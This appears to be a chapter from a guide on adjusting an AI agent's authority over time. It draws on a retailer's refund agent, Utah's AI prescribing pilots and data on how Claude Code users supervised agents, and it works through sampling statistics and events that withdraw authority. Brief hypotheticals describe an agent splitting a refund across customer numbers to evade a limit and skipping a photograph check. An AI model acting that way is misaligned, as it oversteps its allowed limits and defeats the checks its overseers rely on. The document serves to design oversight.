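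Under a rule Boyle wrote for this, if a supplier announces a deadline after his last review and it expires before his next one, the agent may order up to half the value of what the retailer bought from that supplier last year. The retailer bought $36,000 of lights last year, so the payment system allows $18,000 and blocks the rest. If silence had counted as consent, the retailer would have committed $40,000 without anyone reviewing the order. A ban on ordering without approval would have left it with no lights in December. The agent can't raise the limit by proposing a bigger order, because the limit depends on last year's purchases. It also can't create an emergency by asking late, because the time on the supplier's email shows when the deadline was announced.

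## Widening or narrowing an agent's authority over time

Every limit in the retailer's order began as a guess. Keller reviews any refund that takes a customer's total above $500 in 30 days, but nobody had evidence that $500 was better than $300 or $800. After a few months the managers will know more about their agents, and will want to hand some decisions over to them and take others back.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

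In October 2026 Utah began letting an AI system write first prescriptions for acne, through an app from Nolla Health. Adults scan their faces and answer questions, and the system chooses from pre-approved treatments. It can't prescribe pills or treat severe acne. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. The system then prescribes on its own, and a physician reviews each case afterwards, up to 500 patients. After that, physicians check only a sample.

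Published accounts of the Utah pilot differ on how many physicians review prescriptions at the start and how often prescriptions are sampled at the end. According to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), which quotes the company, two physicians independently approve each of the first 100 prescriptions, and the final sample is 10% a month plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) mentions one physician at the start and a weekly sample at the end. The company told ABC that the system needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state to advance a stage.

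The company can't give its own AI system more authority unilaterally. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also requires every party to sign any change to the safety protocol. The contract runs for only 12 months, so the AI's authority ends if nobody acts to extend it.

In the first stage, the absence of serious harm is weak evidence that the AI is safe on its own, because physicians may have stopped dangerous prescriptions it proposed. It shows only that the AI and the physicians are safe together. Until the AI starts prescribing alone, the rate at which physicians agree with it is more informative.

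Utah had already had a similar dispute over Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions. In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately, and the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a licensed physician was still reviewing every refill. About three months into the pilot, an update on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. Physician review is a good reason to let the first phase continue, but it doesn't support starting the second.

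### What a clean record shows

Suppose physicians review *n* independent cases and find no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 100 clean cases, the error rate could still be as high as about 3%, and after 500, about 0.6%. If the physicians noticed only half the errors, these upper bounds would double to about 6% and 1.2%.

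This helps catch common mistakes but is almost useless for catching rare disasters. If the system seriously harmed one patient in 10,000, there would be a 95% chance that none of the first 500 patients was seriously harmed. Bringing the upper bound on that rate down to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 patients without such a case. Utah therefore protects against rare disasters mainly by choosing acne creams, which rarely cause serious harm.

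The pass mark also allows some disagreement. With five disagreements in the first 100 cases, the true rate could be as high as about 10%. The company says clinicians had already agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations before the pilot. If it really disagrees with physicians 4% of the time, it has a 79% chance of reaching 95% agreement over 100 cases. At 7% it would still pass 29% of the time, and at 10% only 6% of the time. The test should stop a bad system but will sometimes pass a mediocre one. (Physicians also disagree with one another, so not every disagreement is an error.)

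Utah set stricter thresholds for Legion, whose AI renews psychiatric medication. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, physicians review the AI's first 250 decisions before the prescriptions go out and must agree with more than 98% of them. They review the next 1,000 afterwards and must agree with more than 99%. The AI must also hand a patient to a clinician at once if it detects, for example, signs of suicidality, mania or pregnancy. Legion's AI has less discretion than Nolla's, since it can't start a treatment or change a dose, but its mistakes could do more damage.

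An overall figure can also hide a group the system serves badly. If only 20 of Nolla's first 500 patients had very dark skin, a clean record for those 20 would leave an upper bound of 14%. Counting each group separately solves this, but takes longer. According to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an article by the law firm Dinsmore, physicians must check Doctronic's first 250 renewals in each class of drug. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* instead describes the requirement as covering the first 250 patients. With 250 clean cases in one class, the upper bound is 1.2%. If the 250 are spread evenly over ten classes, it is 11% for each.

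### How users extend trust in practice

Most people who delegate to agents have no schedule like Utah's. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, shows what users of Claude Code did when the choice was theirs. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops.)

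The agent also provided some of the oversight by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not have stopped at the right moments.

Anthropic thinks experienced users have changed how they supervise, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* counters that these users "don't intervene much more often". Interruptions could also rise without any gain in skill. A new user who dislikes a command can refuse it when the agent asks, while someone who has turned off the requests has to interrupt, so part of the rise may be the same corrections made in a different way. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges,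 and people who distrust the agent probably give up long before their 750th session.

The study did not measure how many of the agent's mistakes each group caught, so it cannot distinguish skill from drift. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, so many of them were useful. But among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025 while the agent's success on their hardest tasks doubled. The number of interventions is therefore a poor measure of skill, whether it rises or falls.

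The growth in the longest turns looks more like drift. They went from under 25 minutes to over 45 in about three months, rising smoothly without a jump when a new model came out. People who reassessed each model would probably have extended its freedom in steps. But users may have lost little protection by giving up approvals, since the testers in Anthropic's later trial approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

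Skilled users should at least vary their supervision by task, and some do. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes engineers who rely on an automated check for nearly all their work but return to manual review before the agent changes live infrastructure or writes to a colleague. Anthropic chose these customers for a marketing article, so they may not be typical. Claude has worked nine times as long between interruptions since the automated check became the default, so many users' agents gained freedom because a supplier changed a setting.

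### Raising the refund limit

Suppose Keller wants to raise the refund limit from $500 to $800. Ten claims a day fall between those amounts, and reviewing them takes five minutes each, or 50 minutes a day.

The first step is *shadow running*, in which the agent records what it would do but takes no action. For 30 days it writes down whether it would pay each claim, and Keller decides without seeing its answer. This is a harder test than Utah's first stage, where physicians approve a prescription the AI has already written and may be swayed by it.

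Keller and the agent disagree on 12 of the first 300 claims. Boyle reads those 12 files without knowing who gave which answer. He finds that the agent would have paid three false claims and that Keller refused nine honest ones. A false claim that fooled them both would not show up as a disagreement, so Boyle also plants some false claims among the real ones.

Keller's review would therefore have stopped a bad payment in three of 300 cases, or 1%, though the true rate could be as high as 2.6%. A false claim in this range costs about $650, so each review prevents an average loss of $6.50, or $17 if the rate is 2.6%. By the earlier ranking, five minutes spent on large orders would prevent $20 in losses, so Keller's time is better spent there even then.

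Shadow running can't show how customers will react. Once fraudsters learn that no person looks at claims below $800, they may send more claims for $790. The second step is to raise the limit for half the customers, chosen at random, and review every payment the next day. If claims in that half climb from five a day to nine while the other half stays at five, the higher limit is attracting them. During this step the payment system caps the agents' payments in this range at $4,000 a day, so a sudden failure can't cost much before Keller sees it.

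If the second month goes well, the limit rises for everyone and Keller switches to reviewing a sample. The campaign group Public Citizen (2026) objects that in pilots like Utah's, human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". It does, and this saves reviewers time, but the gaps between reviews must be short enough for somebody to notice when the agent gets worse.

Suppose false claims jump to 10% of payments, or one a day. If Keller reviews one random payment a day and recognises 60% of the false ones, he or she will take about 17 days on average to find the first, by which time the retailer will have lost about $11,000. Three reviews a day would cut this to about six days and $3,600. Keller should base the number of reviews on how much the retailer can afford to lose before anyone notices, and should also read every complaint, because complaints reveal problems faster than a random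 sample does.

After each failure, the managers should rerun the case and search past payments for the same mistake. The kind of failure matters more than the number of failures. The managers accepted some losses to clever forged photographs when they raised the limit. But if an agent splits a $1,200 refund into two payments under different customer numbers, that single case is enough reason to lower the limit, because the agent may be evading other limits too.

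### Events that withdraw authority

Some events should lower the limit even if nothing has gone wrong, because they change the agent or its work enough that the earlier tests no longer apply. The managers should list these events when they raise the limit, because once people are used to the convenience, they will tend to find reasons why a given change doesn't count.

| Event | What happens at once | What restores the $800 limit |
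|---|---|---|
| New model, instructions, tools or supplier's default settings | The new version gets a $500 limit | A rerun of the 300 stored claims, then a week of shadow running |
| New kind of claim, such as a new product range | The limit is $500 for those claims only | Shadow running on those claims |
| Changed surroundings, such as a new returns policy or twice the usual claims | The limit returns to $500 | Two weeks of satisfactory reviews |
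| An agent evades a limit | Every refund agent returns to $500 | The managers find the cause and test a repair |
| Keller misses more than half the planted errors | Boyle takes over the sample | The limit stays, but Keller must pass a new test |
| Six months pass | The limit returns to $500 | Both managers renew it |

Evasion by one agent lowers the limit for all of them, because copies of a model tend to fail in the same ways. The limit stays the same when Keller misses something, because lowering it would send more decisions to a reviewer who has just failed a test.

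The payment system can enforce the first and last rows itself by checking the model's version number and the date. Either manager alone may lower the limit, but both must agree to raise it, as with any other change to an agent's limits.

A new model is the hardest change to handle because it affects every task at once. If managers took back the 8,000 routine refunds a day, at three minutes each, the work would take them 400 hours a day. For work on that scale, the retailer has to keep the old version running until the new one has passed its tests, and move one kind of task at a time. If the supplier withdraws the old version first, the only realistic fallback is stricter automatic rules and slower refunds. Before depending on any one model, the retailer should find out how much notice its supplier gives of a withdrawal.

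### Pressure to move the limit

Utah's pilot shows how cost can push towards less review. Nolla's prices start at $4.99 a month, which is too little to keep paying two physicians to study every case. The company therefore needs its system to advance to less review, whatever the first 100 cases show. Nolla won't necessarily misreport anything, but this need is a good reason for the state to make the final decision. Keller also stands to gain from less review, because a higher limit would free most of an hour a day, and that is one reason for Boyle to judge the disagreements.

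An impatient manager can also get a clean record by rerunning the trial until the agent passes. An agent with a 3% error rate has only about a 5% chance of handling 100 cases without a mistake, but a 39% chance of doing so at least once in ten such trials. The retailer should set the pass mark before a trial starts and count every trial of the same version of the agent.

Competitive pressure is easy to mistake for evidence that an agent is ready for more authority. If a rival starts paying refunds of up to $1,000 instantly, customers may expect the same speed, which makes delay more expensive for the retailer. But the rival's policy doesn't show Keller how often the retailer's own agent pays false claims.

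Of the bad reasons to widen an agent's authority, a long run without accidents is the most persuasive, because it is some evidence of safety. The space shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew before *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, killing seven people. By the formula above, 24 safe flights are compatible with a loss rate of up to 12%. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, found that NASA's managers put the risk at about one in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer one in 100. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights, and each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), called this the normalisation of deviance. At the retailer, if the refund agent often skips the photograph check and no fraud follows, Keller should record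 each skipped check as a failure, not as proof that the check was unnecessary.

### Gates that change nothing

The opposite mistake is to keep an approval step that no longer affects any outcome. Anthropic argues that requiring people to approve every action creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells agents and would benefit from looser rules, but the evidence on how often reviewers catch problems supports its argument.

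Suppose Boyle has approved 400 requests in a row, and planted errors show that he is still reading them. By the same arithmetic that applies to an agent's clean record, his review could still be stopping up to 0.75% of requests. For changes to suppliers' bank details, where a mistake costs $15,000, the review could be preventing an average loss of up to $112 per request and takes $4 of his time, so he should keep it. For routine $38 refunds, the review could prevent an average loss of at most 29 cents and would cost $3, so he should drop it.

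A gate can also deter people without stopping anything. Fraudsters may avoid large claims because they know a person reads them, and Keller would then see only honest ones. Removing the gate for a random half of customers, as in the refund trial, would show whether this is happening.

This arithmetic doesn't apply to decisions that the retailer reserved because they involve values. Even if Keller has agreed with the agents' last 30 suggestions about exceptions to the refund policy, somebody who answers for the policy still has to decide whether the old exceptions are fair, because customers' needs and the retailer's aims can change. Keller could review these suggestions in monthly batches, which would take less time and still leave the decision with a person.
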